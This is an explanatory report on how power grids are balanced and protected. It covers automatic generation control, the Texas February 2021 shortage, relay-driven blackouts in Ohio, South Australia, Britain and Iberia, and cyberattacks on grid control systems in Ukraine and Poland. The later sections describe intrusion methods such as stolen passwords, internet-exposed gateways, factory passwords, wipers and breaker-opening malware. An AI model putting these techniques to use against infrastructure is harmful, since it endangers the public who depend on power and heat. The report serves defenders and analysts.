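AGC signals the area's generators to reduce output by 10 MW, even though the low frequency means the grid as a whole is short of power. Of the area's 20 MW of extra export, governors and customers' motors should have freed up only 10 MW in response to the low frequency. The other 10 MW is the area's own surplus.

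The area that caused the shortage corrects it. If the grid has only one other area, with a B of −200 MW per 0.1 Hz, that area is importing 1,020 MW instead of 1,000. Its ACE is −20 − 40, or −60 MW, so its generators receive a signal to produce 60 MW more. Together the two corrections add a net 50 MW, the amount the grid needs to return to 60 Hz.

In Texas, which shares its frequency with no other area, AGC works from the frequency term alone.

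### Where a person checks the software

AGC recalculates every 4 to 10 seconds and makes each correction without waiting for approval. In normal operation, staff only supervise it. Giri's overview of control-room software calls it the only closed-loop application in a traditional EMS.

Dispatch is largely automatic too. ERCOT's program selects plants and reassigns reserve by itself, according to ERCOT (2025). In PJM, staff can start an extra run of the dispatch program at any time, and a draft revision of PJM's *Manual 12 Balancing Operations* (2017) lists the dispatcher's own adjustments among the inputs. PJM's rules also imply a check before the results take effect, since PJM (2020) based prices on the latest "approved" solution.

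People have more time to question the day-ahead schedule. They can compare the forecast with the weather and start extra plants after the market has closed. They also decide to cut off customers when a shortage develops slowly. Relays disconnect customers when frequency or voltage falls too fast for people to respond.

### Wrong inputs, bad forecasts and lost links

If the state estimator understates the flow on a line, the dispatch that the optimiser finds cheapest may overload that line. AGC is just as vulnerable to bad data. If the export meter in the ACE example had wrongly read 1,050 MW instead of 1,020 MW, ACE would have been +40 MW. Generators would have cut output by 40 MW instead of 10 MW, leaving the area 30 MW short while its screens showed generation and demand in balance.

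The software also uses plant limits, which the owners supply. In the February 2021 cold spell in Texas and neighbouring states, 81% of the outages caused by freezing happened at temperatures above the plant's stated design minimum. Schedules based on those limits included capacity that wasn't available.

Forecast errors do the most harm when operators discover them too late to start another plant. A small error uses up some of the reserve, and a larger one leaves too little to cover the next failure. Kroposki's *Generative AI for Grid Operations* compares the 67,000 MW expected in an extreme Texas winter with an actual peak of about 69,000 MW in 2021. That gap was nearly as large as ERCOT's minimum reserve. The error on the supply side was much larger, with an average of 34,000 MW of generation unavailable for more than two days.

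A plant that loses its communications link to AGC may stay at its old output, and AGC then has to make up the difference with other plants. If AGC itself stops, staff have to bring the frequency back to its target by other means. The *Technical Specification* (2024) from Australia's market operator, AEMO, includes worked examples of both failures.

The *OE-417 Electric Emergency and Disturbance Report* (2021) records that a control centre in Travis County, Texas, lost all ability to monitor or control its part of the grid from 4 pm to 6:34 pm on 15 February 2021. Texas was then in the middle of the largest deliberate power cuts in American history, but the entry attributes no customer outages to the failure.

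### Texas, February 2021

If every available plant is running at its maximum and their total output is still below demand, the dispatch problem has no solution. Imports can help. On 15 February, operators in the central United States brought in nearly 13,000 MW from further east, but Texas could import only slightly more than 1,000 MW. Once its reserves had run out, Texas could restore the balance only by reducing demand.

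The cold had pushed demand to a winter record of 69,871 MW at 8 pm on 14 February. Overnight, plants failed one after another because equipment froze or gas ran short. FERC and NERC reconstructed the next two hours minute by minute:

| Time, 15 February | Frequency | Total cuts ordered | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00:15 | 59.958 Hz | None | Reserve is below the 2,300 MW minimum, and ERCOT declares an emergency |
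| 01:20 | 59.944 Hz | 1,000 MW | Operators order the first cut |
| 01:26 | 60.001 Hz | 1,000 MW | Frequency briefly recovers |
| 01:45 | 59.820 Hz | 2,000 MW | Another 1,500 MW of generation has failed |
| 01:50 | 59.496 Hz | 5,000 MW | Five more generators have failed |
| 01:51 | Below 59.4 Hz | 5,000 MW | A nine-minute timer starts on generator relays |
| 01:54 | 59.304 Hz | 5,000 MW | Frequency reaches its lowest point |
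| 01:55 | Back above 59.4 Hz | 8,500 MW | The timer stops after 4 minutes 23 seconds |
| 02:02 | Above 60 Hz | 10,500 MW | The last cuts are still taking effect |

The timer, which had 4 minutes and 37 seconds left, was part of the relays that protect generators from running too long at low frequency. If it had expired, the relays would have disconnected about 17,000 MW more generation, over a quarter of what was still running, and ERCOT's whole grid might have gone dark.

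Operators could not rely on automatic load shedding to keep generators connected. In Texas it started at 59.3 Hz, so the frequency could stay just above that level, too high to trigger the cuts but low enough to keep the generators' disconnection timer running. Relays disconnected about 276 MW of demand because the frequency came so close to their setting, but nearly all the cuts came from operators' orders.

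They had time to give those orders because the plants failed in many small steps. The grid's inertia also stayed between 254 and 349 gigawatt-seconds, far above the 94 that ERCOT treats as critical. But by 1:18 am the governors had little room left to respond, and the loss of a generator producing just 133 MW lowered the frequency by 0.031 Hz. If a large plant had suddenly failed then, the frequency could have fallen below 59.3 Hz before anyone reacted. FERC and NERC said only a detailed simulation could show how far a blackout would then have spread.

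The grid did not collapse, but the shortage continued. The cuts peaked at 20,000 MW that evening and lasted nearly three days. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for as long as four days, and at least 210 people died, most from causes connected to the outages. Operators had planned to rotate the cuts so that no one would be without power for long. They struggled because they also had to spare hospitals and other critical users, and keep at least a quarter of demand available for automatic load shedding.

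The cuts may also have deepened the shortage. ERCOT decided how many megawatts to cut, but local companies chose which circuits to switch off. Most of the gas production and processing sites that investigators surveyed were not on the lists of protected customers. Some lost power, which reduced the supply of gas to power stations that the grid needed. FERC and NERC could not establish how much gas was lost this way, because the weather was also cutting power to the same sites.

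## Automatic protection and the blackouts that outran operators

ERCOT's operators kept the Texas grid running in February 2021 partly because its power stations failed in small steps, giving the operators minutes to order power cuts. In the blackouts described here, automatic devices disconnected lines, generators or customers within seconds, before anyone in a control room could respond. None of these events was a cyberattack, and most of the devices worked as their owners had set them to.

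### How a relay works

A protection relay usually signals a circuit breaker to open only if a measurement stays beyond a set limit for longer than a set delay. NERC's *Agenda Board of Trustees Meeting* (2026) gives the example of a relay that disconnects a large customer when the voltage falls to 85% of normal for 30 seconds. Because of the delay, a much deeper dip that lasted a tenth of a second would not trigger it.

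The delay lets brief disturbances pass. It also gives the relay nearest to a short circuit time to act first, so that a fault on one line doesn't disconnect others.

On a long high-voltage line, current alone is a poor guide, because a heavy but harmless flow can resemble a distant short circuit. Many relays therefore divide voltage by current to obtain the impedance:

Z = V / I

A short circuit pulls the voltage down and the current up, so Z drops. The lower it is, the closer the fault.

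Suppose that a relay on a 345 kV line normally measures 199 kV between one wire and the ground, and a current of 800 amperes. Z, the voltage divided by the current, is then about 249 ohms. The relay also acts as a backup for the next line along, so it disconnects its own line if Z stays below 100 ohms for a second or two. Some neighbouring lines then fail, the current rises to 1,900 amperes and the voltage sags to 180 kV, which reduces Z to about 95 ohms. The relay disconnects a line that the grid badly needs, even though there is no short circuit. Real relays also measure how far the current lags behind the voltage, which makes this mistake rarer but still possible.

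### How a cascade spreads

A relay of this backup type disconnected a fourth 345 kV line in Ohio at 16:05:57 on 14 August 2003, long after FirstEnergy's alarms had stopped working. The line was carrying power shifted from the three lines that had already failed, at low voltage, and the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found no fault on it.

Its load moved to other lines in Ohio and then Michigan, where more relays measured high current and low voltage and disconnected those lines too. By 16:10:38 the direct routes into the area were disconnected. About 3,700 MW surged around the other side of Lake Erie instead, through Pennsylvania, New York and Ontario. Relays along that route split the region into islands, and most of the islands with too little generation lost power. By 16:13 more than 500 generating units at 265 power stations had shut down. The cascade took seven minutes, and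 most of the disconnections came in the last three.

Each relay measures conditions at one place and protects one piece of equipment. Disconnecting an overloaded line protects that line but shifts its power to the next one, which is then overloaded even more. Owners also have good reason to choose cautious settings, because a large transformer is expensive and slow to replace, while the cost of a blackout falls mostly on other people. Looser settings would risk damaging equipment, and a grid with burnt-out transformers could take months to repair, whereas one that has disconnected itself can usually restart within hours or days.

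Cascades of overloads still happen. In the Czech Republic on 4 July 2025, a broken wire took a 400 kV line out of service. A couple of minutes later an unexpected drop in generation caused growing overloads on other lines, according to ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026).

### Automatic load shedding

In automatic load shedding, relays in local substations measure the frequency and open the breakers on whole circuits when it drops below a set level. Engineers set the relays to act in steps, so that one group of circuits disconnects first and another follows only if the frequency keeps falling.

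Each step takes time to work, perhaps 0.3 seconds for the relay and its breaker together. In the earlier example of a grid that loses 1,000 MW, the frequency falls at 0.21 Hz per second, so it would drop only about another 0.06 Hz before the first customers were disconnected. If it fell at 6 Hz per second, it would drop 1.8 Hz in the same time and pass several steps before the first had taken effect, which is roughly what happened in South Australia.

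### South Australia, 28 September 2016

On the afternoon of 28 September 2016, tornadoes brought down high-voltage lines in South Australia. Wind was supplying nearly half of the state's demand of about 1,800 MW, and neighbouring Victoria was supplying a third. The damaged lines caused six voltage dips within two minutes.

Wind turbines are supposed to stay connected through a voltage dip, and at first they did. But many had control software that stopped them or cut their output to prevent damage once the number of dips within a set period exceeded a limit. Nine wind farms together lost 456 MW in less than seven seconds. AEMO, the system operator, didn't know the limit existed, because the models the wind farms had supplied left it out.

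The missing power came in from Victoria, and the flow on the main link jumped far above its normal maximum. Within a second, automatic protection disconnected the link. The state had lost about half its supply and had little inertia, so its frequency fell too fast for load shedding to stop the fall. About 850,000 customers lost power.

AEMO's investigation concluded that South Australia would have stayed connected to Victoria and avoided the blackout if the turbines had not suddenly reduced their output. The turbines had plenty of wind, but a setting in their software made them cut output. The owners later changed that setting without altering the machinery. AEMO found that wind's dependence on the weather, which critics of wind power had blamed, was not a material factor.

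### Great Britain, 9 August 2019

Lightning struck a 400 kV line north of London at 16:52 on 9 August 2019. Relays cleared the fault in under a tenth of a second, and the line returned to service about 20 seconds later. The grid handles such strikes routinely, but this one set off a series of generation losses, which National Grid ESO's investigation reconstructed:

| What disconnected | Loss | Reason |
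|---|---|---|
| Hornsea offshore wind farm | 737 MW | Its control system responded badly to the voltage dip |
| Steam turbine at Little Barford gas plant | 244 MW | Its speed sensors disagreed |
| Many small local generators | About 500 MW | Their protection mistook the disturbance for a loss of connection to the grid |
| Gas turbine at Little Barford | 210 MW | Steam pressure built up after the steam turbine stopped |

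Hornsea's controls were meant to steady the voltage by adjusting reactive power. Instead, the adjustments began to swing back and forth, and the swings grew until the turbines' own protection disconnected them. Ørsted, the wind farm's owner, updated the software the next day.

The small generators have protective relays that stop them from energising a section of network that has been disconnected from the grid, where repair crews might assume the wires are dead. Some of these relays respond to a sudden shift in the timing of the voltage, and others to a rapid change in frequency. The lightning strike and the falling frequency produced both conditions.

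National Grid ESO was holding about 1,000 MW of response, enough for the largest single loss it expected, but the four losses totalled nearly 1,700 MW. Frequency steadied at 49.1 Hz, then fell again when the gas turbine stopped. At 48.8 Hz, load shedding began and cut about 5% of demand, and the frequency was back to normal within minutes. The cuts disconnected over a million customers for nearly an hour, according to the UK Energy Research Centre's commentary *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026).

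Many people noticed the disruption to trains more than the power cuts. A software setting made about 60 electric trains around London shut down when the frequency fell below 49 Hz, although the railway had power throughout. Many couldn't restart until a technician arrived, and passengers sat on blocked lines for hours. The railway took far longer to recover than the grid.

### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

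At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026), a lecture by a power engineer at Imperial College London, reports that the blackout affected about 55 million people and more than 30,000 MW of supply. A panel of 49 experts from European grid operators and regulators investigated for ten months and published its final report on 20 March 2026. The accompanying briefing, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), describes the event as Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first caused by overvoltage.

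#### The half hour before

The day was mild and sunny. Wind and solar supplied about 70% of Spain's generation, much of it in the south-west, and Spain was exporting about 5,000 MW. Voltages had been varying noticeably since 10:30 but were mostly within limits.

From 12:03 to 12:08, power and voltage on the Iberian grid oscillated 0.63 times a second. The panel traced this oscillation to inverter-type equipment in one area of southern Spain, and Bialek attributes it to faulty controls at a solar plant. From 12:19 to 12:22 there was a slower oscillation, about 0.2 times a second, of a kind engineers already knew. Generators in Iberia were speeding up and slowing down against those in eastern Europe, like weights joined by a long spring.

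Spanish and French operators followed their agreed procedure. They cut exports to France, partly by reducing solar output in the south, and reconnected lines inside Spain (ten 400 kV lines, by Bialek's count) to connect the grid more tightly. They also changed how they controlled the direct-current link to France, and the oscillations died away.

These measures raised the voltage as a side effect, because less power was flowing over more lines and each line carried less. The operators had also switched off some reactors, which absorb reactive power, because voltage was dipping during the oscillations. At 12:32 the voltages on the 400 kV network were still below 420 kV and the oscillations had gone, so the grid appeared to be recovering.

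#### The last 84 seconds

The table follows the panel's reconstruction, as told in Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltages start to rise. Over the next minute large renewable plants cut output by about 500 MW, and smaller wind and solar units lose another 208 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with 355 MW of generation behind it |
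| 12:33:16 | 727 MW of solar generation disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Another 928 MW of wind and solar disconnects in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and load shedding starts |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect; the link to Morocco has already gone |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects, and the grid collapses |

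The large plants that cut their output were following changed schedules, not responding to an emergency. Most Spanish wind and solar plants ran at a fixed power factor, so the reactive power they absorbed changed in proportion to the useful power they generated. If plants absorb 20 MVAr (megavolt-amperes reactive, the unit of reactive power) for every 100 MW they generate, a cut of 500 MW removes 100 MVAr of absorption, which pushes the voltage up even if it is already too high. Faster schedule changes also meant faster voltage changes. ENTSO-E's panel compared some of these changes to switching equipment on or off.

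The Granada transformer made matters worse in the same way. Just before it disconnected, it was absorbing 165 MVAr of reactive power, and the voltage on its 400 kV side was 417.9 kV, according to *The Iberian Blackout* (2025), a study of the collapse. That was well below Spain's limit of 435 kV, but the transformer's overvoltage protection disconnected it anyway. Without that absorption, the voltage rose elsewhere and other plants disconnected.

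By 12:33:19 so much generation had disconnected that the frequency was falling too. Load shedding in both countries worked as designed, but it was the wrong response to this problem because it dealt only with frequency. Bialek explains that the disconnected customers had been absorbing reactive power, and that losing them further reduced the flow on the lines. Voltage rose again and more generators disconnected.

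Events moved so fast that the overvoltage in Spain did not count as a voltage violation under Europe's classification of grid incidents. Voltage stayed above 110% of its nominal value for only 16 seconds, according to a section of the final report reproduced by gruizlegal (2026) in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)*, and a violation must last more than 30 seconds. The earlier oscillations did not breach any of the classification's criteria either.

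#### Why nothing held the voltage down

The panel found no single root cause. Its simulations indicate that larger reactive power margins could have prevented the cascade. Most of the factors it identified explain why those margins were missing or came too late.

Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV at times, while the usual European maximum is 420 kV. Generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age, so a permitted voltage could be close to the level at which plants were allowed to disconnect. Some disconnected sooner because their owners had set the overvoltage protection below the required level, or without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass.

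Conventional power stations were supposed to provide the fast, continuous voltage control that renewable plants did not. Several large ones met their reactive power target less than 75% of the time. The rules didn't say how quickly the stations had to respond, and they faced no penalty for falling short. Bialek notes that only ten conventional stations were providing this service and that few were in the south, so most were too far away to correct the voltage there.

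Spain also had unused reactors. About 58% of reactor capacity was connected at 12:32, but staff had to choose and switch each reactor by hand, and the voltage rose faster than they could switch them.

Rooftop solar also contributed, in a way operators couldn't observe. Data from two inverter manufacturers showed small systems disconnecting as the voltage rose. Customers who had been using their own solar power then drew power from the grid instead. This and the higher demand caused by the raised voltage itself increased the net demand of local networks by about 317 MW. The extra flow into these networks reduced the load on some transmission lines, which raised the voltage there.

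Some of the sequence may never be known. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel admitting that several plant owners had no recordings showing why their generators disconnected before the blackout. The clocks on some equipment were also too inaccurate to put events in order. The evidence supports the overall mechanism well, but how to divide the blame is less certain.

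#### Were renewables to blame?

The blackout fed a political dispute over Spain's reliance on wind and solar and its plan to close its nuclear plants. The government and some experts rejected the link, Maturana and Blackburn (2026) reported for Euronews. In October 2025, Damian Cortinas, who chairs ENTSO-E's board, said that Spain's growing use of renewables played no role and that nothing in the findings pointed to a cyberattack, according to The Sun Malaysia's *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage*.

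The panel simulated the blackout with significantly higher inertia to test the common criticism that solar power leaves a grid without enough of it. In the simulation, Spain and Portugal still fell out of step with the rest of Europe. Red Eléctrica (2025), Spain's system operator, had already pointed out that inertia that day was above ENTSO-E's recommended level.

Cortinas's denial is still too broad. The final report lists the fixed power factor of renewable plants among the causes, and sudden changes in their output helped start the voltage rise. But the plants ran at a fixed power factor because Spanish rules required it. Portugal requires its renewable plants to help control voltage, and Bialek says it had no voltage problem of its own until Spain's collapse brought it down. According to UKERC, Red Eléctrica had identified the gap in the Spanish rules and was waiting for regulators to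 approve a change.

The critics have a stronger argument, which is that more gas or nuclear plants running in the south might have held the voltage down. This assumes the plants would have followed the rules, which several conventional plants that day did not. Bialek, who does not oppose renewables, thinks Spain expanded them quickly without adapting its controls enough, and that Britain, Ireland and Australia did better. He also worries more broadly that inverters replace physical behaviour with programmed behaviour: "Physics never fails but software can." The evidence therefore suggests that the way Spain controlled its plants mattered more than their energy source.

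Red Eléctrica and the generators still blame each other. Red Eléctrica maintains that its reactors worked properly and could not replace the fast control that certain power stations failed to deliver. The generators reply that Red Eléctrica knew about the voltage problems, according to El Món's *La CNMC sanciona a Naturgy, Iberdrola, Endesa y Repsol por el apagón*. ENTSO-E's panel had no mandate to assign liability. *Spain's competition watchdog opens nearly 100 sanctioning proceedings over 2025 blackout* (González, 2026) reports that the Spanish regulator, the CNMC, opened many disciplinary cases in April 2026 but stressed that these did not in themselves attribute the blackout to the companies.

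By December 2026 the CNMC had calculated its first proposed fines. They are for minor infringements, which carry a maximum fine of €600,000, according to Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026). El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) reports that the three cases the CNMC classed as very serious include those against Iberdrola and Redeia, Red Eléctrica's parent company.

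#### What the panel recommended

The panel wants renewable plants to respond to voltage instead of running at a fixed power factor, and reactors to switch automatically. It recommends that Spain keep its 400 kV grid between 380 and 420 kV, which would restore a margin before generators disconnect. Operators should check the protection settings of generators and investigate every unexpected disconnection in normal operation, since it may reveal a wrong setting before an emergency. New rooftop solar systems should be able to stay connected through brief high voltage.

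It also recommends smoother changes in output, more high-resolution sensors to detect oscillations, and emergency schemes that respond to fast changes in voltage. Load shedding should account for local solar power, because disconnecting a circuit with many solar panels can remove more generation than demand. Power Magazine notes that all the recommendations are voluntary. Spain has begun to authorise renewable plants to control voltage.

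Much of this gives more work to automatic devices. That is reasonable, since nobody could have switched enough reactors by hand in 84 seconds, but it makes checking their settings more important. The problem also extends beyond Spain. The panel found very similar causes behind a 2024 incident in south-eastern Europe, and in April 2026 another ENTSO-E panel concluded that overvoltage had blacked out North Macedonia, as Balkan Green Energy News reported.

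### Data centres that disconnect themselves

Large customers have protection too. Servers can't tolerate even a brief loss of voltage, so data centres have battery-backed power supplies that take over within milliseconds. When a data centre switches to its batteries, it keeps working but stops drawing power from the grid.

On the evening of 10 July 2024, a piece of equipment failed on a 230 kV line in northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres. Because many faults clear by themselves, the line's automatic controls tried several times to reconnect it. The fault and the reconnection attempts caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds. Relays handled each dip correctly. But many of the data centres' power supplies counted the dips, much as the South Australian turbines had, and after three within a minute they switched to backup power and stayed there until staff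 reconnected them by hand. The grid lost about 1,500 MW of demand, according to NERC's review of the incident.

The eastern North American grid is so large that its frequency rose only to about 60.05 Hz. Local voltage was more of a concern. It rose as the lines carried less power, and operators had to switch off capacitors to lower it. No blackout followed, but a bigger loss of load could raise voltage until generators disconnect, as they did in Spain. An attacker who controlled enough large loads could try to cause such a swing.

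NERC has analysed many such losses in the eastern and Texas grids since 2022, and says planning studies did not predict them. In September 2025 it sent grid companies recommendations. The companies' responses showed that they generally lacked adequate procedures for what NERC calls computational load, which includes AI training, cryptocurrency mining and ordinary data centres. In April 2026 NERC's management asked the board to approve a Level 3 alert, the third in NERC's history, for release on 4 May.

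The draft in NERC's board papers sets out seven actions. Grid companies should find out how each data centre's protection works, including when it switches to backup power and when it returns, and include this in their models. They should study at least once a year how much demand could disconnect at the same time, and repeat their reviews when a site grows or changes its settings. They should test new sites before connecting them, and change the grid where necessary so that an ordinary fault doesn't cause a loss of demand. The remaining actions are to install fault recorders and to give control rooms a direct line to data centre staff.

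Grid companies had to report their progress by 3 August 2026, but the alert does not require them to carry out the actions, and there is no penalty if they don't. The alert doesn't apply to the data centres, which were not registered with NERC and so fell outside its rules. For now, grid companies can influence a data centre's settings mainly through the conditions they attach to its connection. NERC is drafting registration criteria and a binding standard that would cover computational loads.

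## Cyberattacks that reached grid control systems

The blackouts in Ohio, South Australia and Spain were unintentional, but attackers in Ukraine have deliberately cut off customers' power by taking over the computers that send commands to circuit breakers. Others have since disabled control equipment across Poland and, if newspaper reports are right, shut down a small generator in Britain. A Chinese group has spent years inside American utilities' computer networks without switching anything off.

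### How intruders reach the equipment

A utility's control network is supposed to be separate from its office computers, but some connection usually exists. Managers want live data from the grid, engineers log in from home, and suppliers maintain their equipment remotely. An intruder who has broken into the office computers looks for one of these connections to reach the control network.

Intruders often begin by stealing a password, with a deceptive email or by breaking into the gateway that staff use to connect from outside. They then explore the office network, sometimes for months, until they find an account with access to the control network. Their login with that account looks like any other. They still have to learn which screen or device controls which breaker.

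A small wind farm's substation is unstaffed, and maintenance companies connect to it through a single gateway, over the internet or a mobile link. There may be no office network for an attacker to cross first, so anyone who gets through the gateway may already be on the same network as the control equipment.

The harm then depends on what the intruders do with their access:

| Action | Immediate effect on customers | What recovery requires |
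|---|---|---|
| Steal access and wait | None | Finding every stolen account and hidden way in |
| Blind the operators | None, unless something else goes wrong | Restoring computers and communication links |
| Open breakers | Power cut | Closing the breakers, remotely or by hand |
| Destroy control devices | Often none at first | Repairing or replacing equipment at each site |

Opening a breaker causes the most obvious harm but is the easiest to undo, because nothing is broken. Attackers who want a longer power cut also stop operators from seeing the state of the grid, or destroy the devices that would close the breakers again. Wrecking a large transformer or generator would be far worse, but no publicly confirmed cyberattack on a grid has done this.

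### Ukraine, December 2015

The first publicly confirmed blackout caused by hackers took place in Ukraine on 23 December 2015. Months earlier, the attackers had entered the office networks of three regional distribution companies through emails with infected attachments. They collected passwords there and used the companies' remote connections to reach the control systems.

That afternoon they opened breakers at dozens of substations, hitting the three companies within about half an hour of one another. They then wiped control-room computers and corrupted the small devices that pass commands to substations, so operators couldn't close the breakers from their desks. They also flooded a customer phone line with calls.

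ICS-CERT, the US government team that then dealt with industrial cyber incidents, reported that about 225,000 customers lost power. Security Affairs' *Russia-linked Sandworm APT implicated in major cyber attack on Poland's power grid* reports around 230,000 people. These measures differ slightly because one customer can be a whole household. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours.

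In October 2020 the US Justice Department charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, over this and other attacks. Security researchers call the group behind the attacks Sandworm, which ESET, a Slovak security company, says is commonly identified with the GRU's Unit 74455. Russia denies involvement, and an indictment is only an accusation, but few researchers now dispute that the GRU was responsible.

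### Kyiv, December 2016

Public accounts give less detail about how the attackers entered the network of Ukrenergo, Ukraine's transmission company. Shortly before midnight on 17 December 2016, they opened breakers at a high-voltage substation just north of Kyiv. The outage cut about a fifth of the city's power consumption at that time of night and lasted a little over an hour.

The outage was smaller than the one in 2015, but the method was more advanced. In 2015 the attackers had manually operated the breakers one by one through the control software. The Kyiv attackers used Industroyer, malware that could communicate directly with substation equipment using the same industrial protocols as control centres. Once they had configured it for a substation, it could send the commands by itself.

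Industroyer also included a tool for disabling a type of protection relay. Dragos, an American industrial security company, argued in 2019 that the attackers had hoped to cause physical damage. Dragos believed they expected operators to hurry to reconnect the lines, which the disabled relays would then fail to protect. The tool didn't work, and Dragos inferred the plan from the code, so its account is plausible but not established.

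ESET and the US indictment both attribute the Kyiv attack to Sandworm.

### Ukraine in 2022

In April 2022, six weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion, Sandworm tried to use a new version of the malware, Industroyer2, against another Ukrainian energy company. Investigators found that the intruders had been in the company's network since at least February, but didn't establish how they got in. The malware was set to open breakers at high-voltage substations on the evening of 8 April, and the attackers had prepared wipers (programs that destroy data) to slow the recovery. CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency team, says it stopped the attack before any customers lost power. ESET, which helped with the investigation, attributed the attack to Sandworm with high confidence.

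The October attack did cause an outage. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, reported a year later that Sandworm had entered a Ukrainian utility's systems by June 2022, but it could not say how the group first got in. On 10 October the attackers used the utility's own control software to open substation breakers, so they needed no specialised malware like Industroyer. Russian missiles struck power facilities across Ukraine the same day. Two days later the attackers wiped computers in the utility's office network.

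Mandiant did not publish the outage's location, its length or the number of customers affected. Missiles were damaging the same grid, so it may be hard to separate the effect of the cyberattack from the missile damage.

### Poland, 29 December 2025

On 29 December 2025, in cold and snowy weather, attackers struck wind farms, solar farms, two heat and power plants and a manufacturing company in Poland. CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency team, investigated and published its *Energy Sector Incident Report* in January 2026. The report covers all the attacks except the one on the smaller heat and power plant. It compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was to destroy.

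#### The wind and solar farms

The attackers hit more than 30 wind and solar farms at the substations that connect them to the local distribution network. Each substation had a gateway that served as a firewall and allowed remote access for maintenance. These gateways were reachable from the internet and accepted a password without a second check, such as a code from a phone.

CERT Polska could not establish exactly how the attackers got through the gateways, because the attackers wiped them afterwards. Some gateways had contained known security flaws for a long time. Companies in the industry also often reuse passwords across sites, so one stolen password may have given the attackers access to several substations. Once inside, they found equipment that still had its factory passwords.

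The attackers loaded corrupted software onto one make of remote terminal unit, which made the units restart endlessly, and deleted the files on another make. In two cases they also disabled protection relays. They erased some of the computers that display a substation's condition, and gave other devices new passwords and unreachable addresses to slow repairs. The pattern of the damage suggests they automated at least part of the work.

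With the remote terminal units broken, the distribution companies could no longer monitor or control the farms. The turbines and solar panels kept generating, because their own controls don't need a connection to the control room, and no customers lost power. The attackers had enough access to interrupt generation too, but according to analyses cited by CERT Polska, losing all the farms at once would not have destabilised the Polish grid that day.

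The attackers damaged key equipment beyond repair, according to Dragos (quoted in The Hacker News, 2026). A disabled relay is more dangerous than a failed communication link, because relays further away must then clear any short circuit.

Some of the damage was avoidable. The disabled relays would have closed their factory account automatically if installers had followed the manufacturer's recommendations. Some of the remote terminal units could check that new software came from the manufacturer, but nobody had turned the check on. The check might not have stopped the attackers, since a known flaw allowed them to bypass it.

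#### The large heat and power plant

The larger plant supplies heat to almost half a million customers. Intruders first entered its network between March and May 2025 and were particularly interested in computers with "scada" in their names. In July they copied the database of user accounts. Suspicious activity resumed late in the year, through a remote-access gateway that again required only a password. CERT Polska couldn't confirm that the same group was responsible for the activity in both periods, although the evidence suggests it was.

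On 29 December the attackers used administrator rights to send a wiper called DynoWiper to computers across the network. Antivirus software didn't detect it, but another security program raised an alert when the wiper began to change decoy files that the program had placed on the computers. The security program stopped DynoWiper on more than 100 machines where it was already running. The attackers altered the wiper and tried again the same day, but this also failed. They also tried to erase servers directly.

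MITRE's *2025 Poland Wiper Attacks*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack methods, records no effect on heat supply. ESET, whose software blocked the wiper, called DynoWiper, found no function in it aimed at industrial equipment. It is hard to say what would have happened if the wiper had succeeded, but the plant might have lost its computers and kept its boilers running, at least for a while.

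The manufacturing company had no connection to the other targets, and CERT Polska thinks the attackers chose it opportunistically. They used a different wiper there, probably written with the help of a language model.

#### The second plant

CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026, describes an attack on a smaller plant that supplies heat to about 50,000 residents. When the steam turbine stopped, staff assumed that contractors doing maintenance that day had made a mistake, and reported the event only for information. CERT Polska looked more closely because it knew about the other attacks.

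Investigators spent more than three months working backwards from the stopped turbine to one of the wind farms. The farm's substation had a mobile router with a SIM card for a private network, which a distribution company ran for communicating with remote sites. Operators generally trusted such networks because they are separate from the internet, but this one let any device on it contact any other.

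After getting through the wind farm's gateway, the attackers took over the router and searched the private network. They found a PLC at the heat plant that still had its factory password and was also connected to the plant's control network. The only direct link between the two sites was the mobile network they shared.

As a precaution, the distribution company required readings and commands to travel over a simple serial link, which makes it harder for an intruder in a substation to reach the company's own systems. But it had set no rules for the router's administration interface, which the installer had connected to the wind farm's main network.

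| Date or time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 December | The attackers begin searching the private mobile network |
| 21 December | They scan the plant's internal network |
| 25 December | They connect to three PLCs, probably to study them |
| 29 December, about 5:30 | They return to the plant's network |
| About 7:00 | The attack on the plant's control systems stops the steam turbine and water treatment system |
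| About 7:30 | Staff start restoring equipment while the attackers are still connected |
| About 10:10 | The attackers' activity in the plant ends |

According to plant staff, the attackers had switched the PLCs to stop mode and locked them with a password. Staff reset the PLCs to their factory settings and reloaded their programs from backups. The outage was short, and no customers lost heat or electricity.

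The reset also deleted the PLCs' logs. The attackers had destroyed evidence too, by damaging the PLC they had used to get in and resetting the wind farm's router and gateway. Investigators could still recover some of the evidence because the router's older software kept its event log through a factory reset.

This was the only one of the Polish attacks known to have stopped generating equipment, and it was nearly mistaken for a contractor's error. CERT Polska believes this was the first real attack observed through a private mobile network. It found that the same open configuration is common in Poland and thinks it is widespread elsewhere. It advises preventing devices on these networks from contacting one another unless they need to, and trusting an outside company's private network no more than the internet.

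#### How close Poland came to a blackout

A senior Polish minister said the attacks had come "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people, according to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*. The UK government claimed in *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* that 500,000 people could have lost electricity.

CERT Polska's findings don't support that figure. The half a million it cites are the larger plant's heat customers, and it saw no threat to the grid's stability from losing the wind and solar farms. A successful attack might still have left people without heating in freezing weather.

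#### Who attacked Poland

Nearly everyone who has investigated blames Russian state hackers, but they disagree about which ones.

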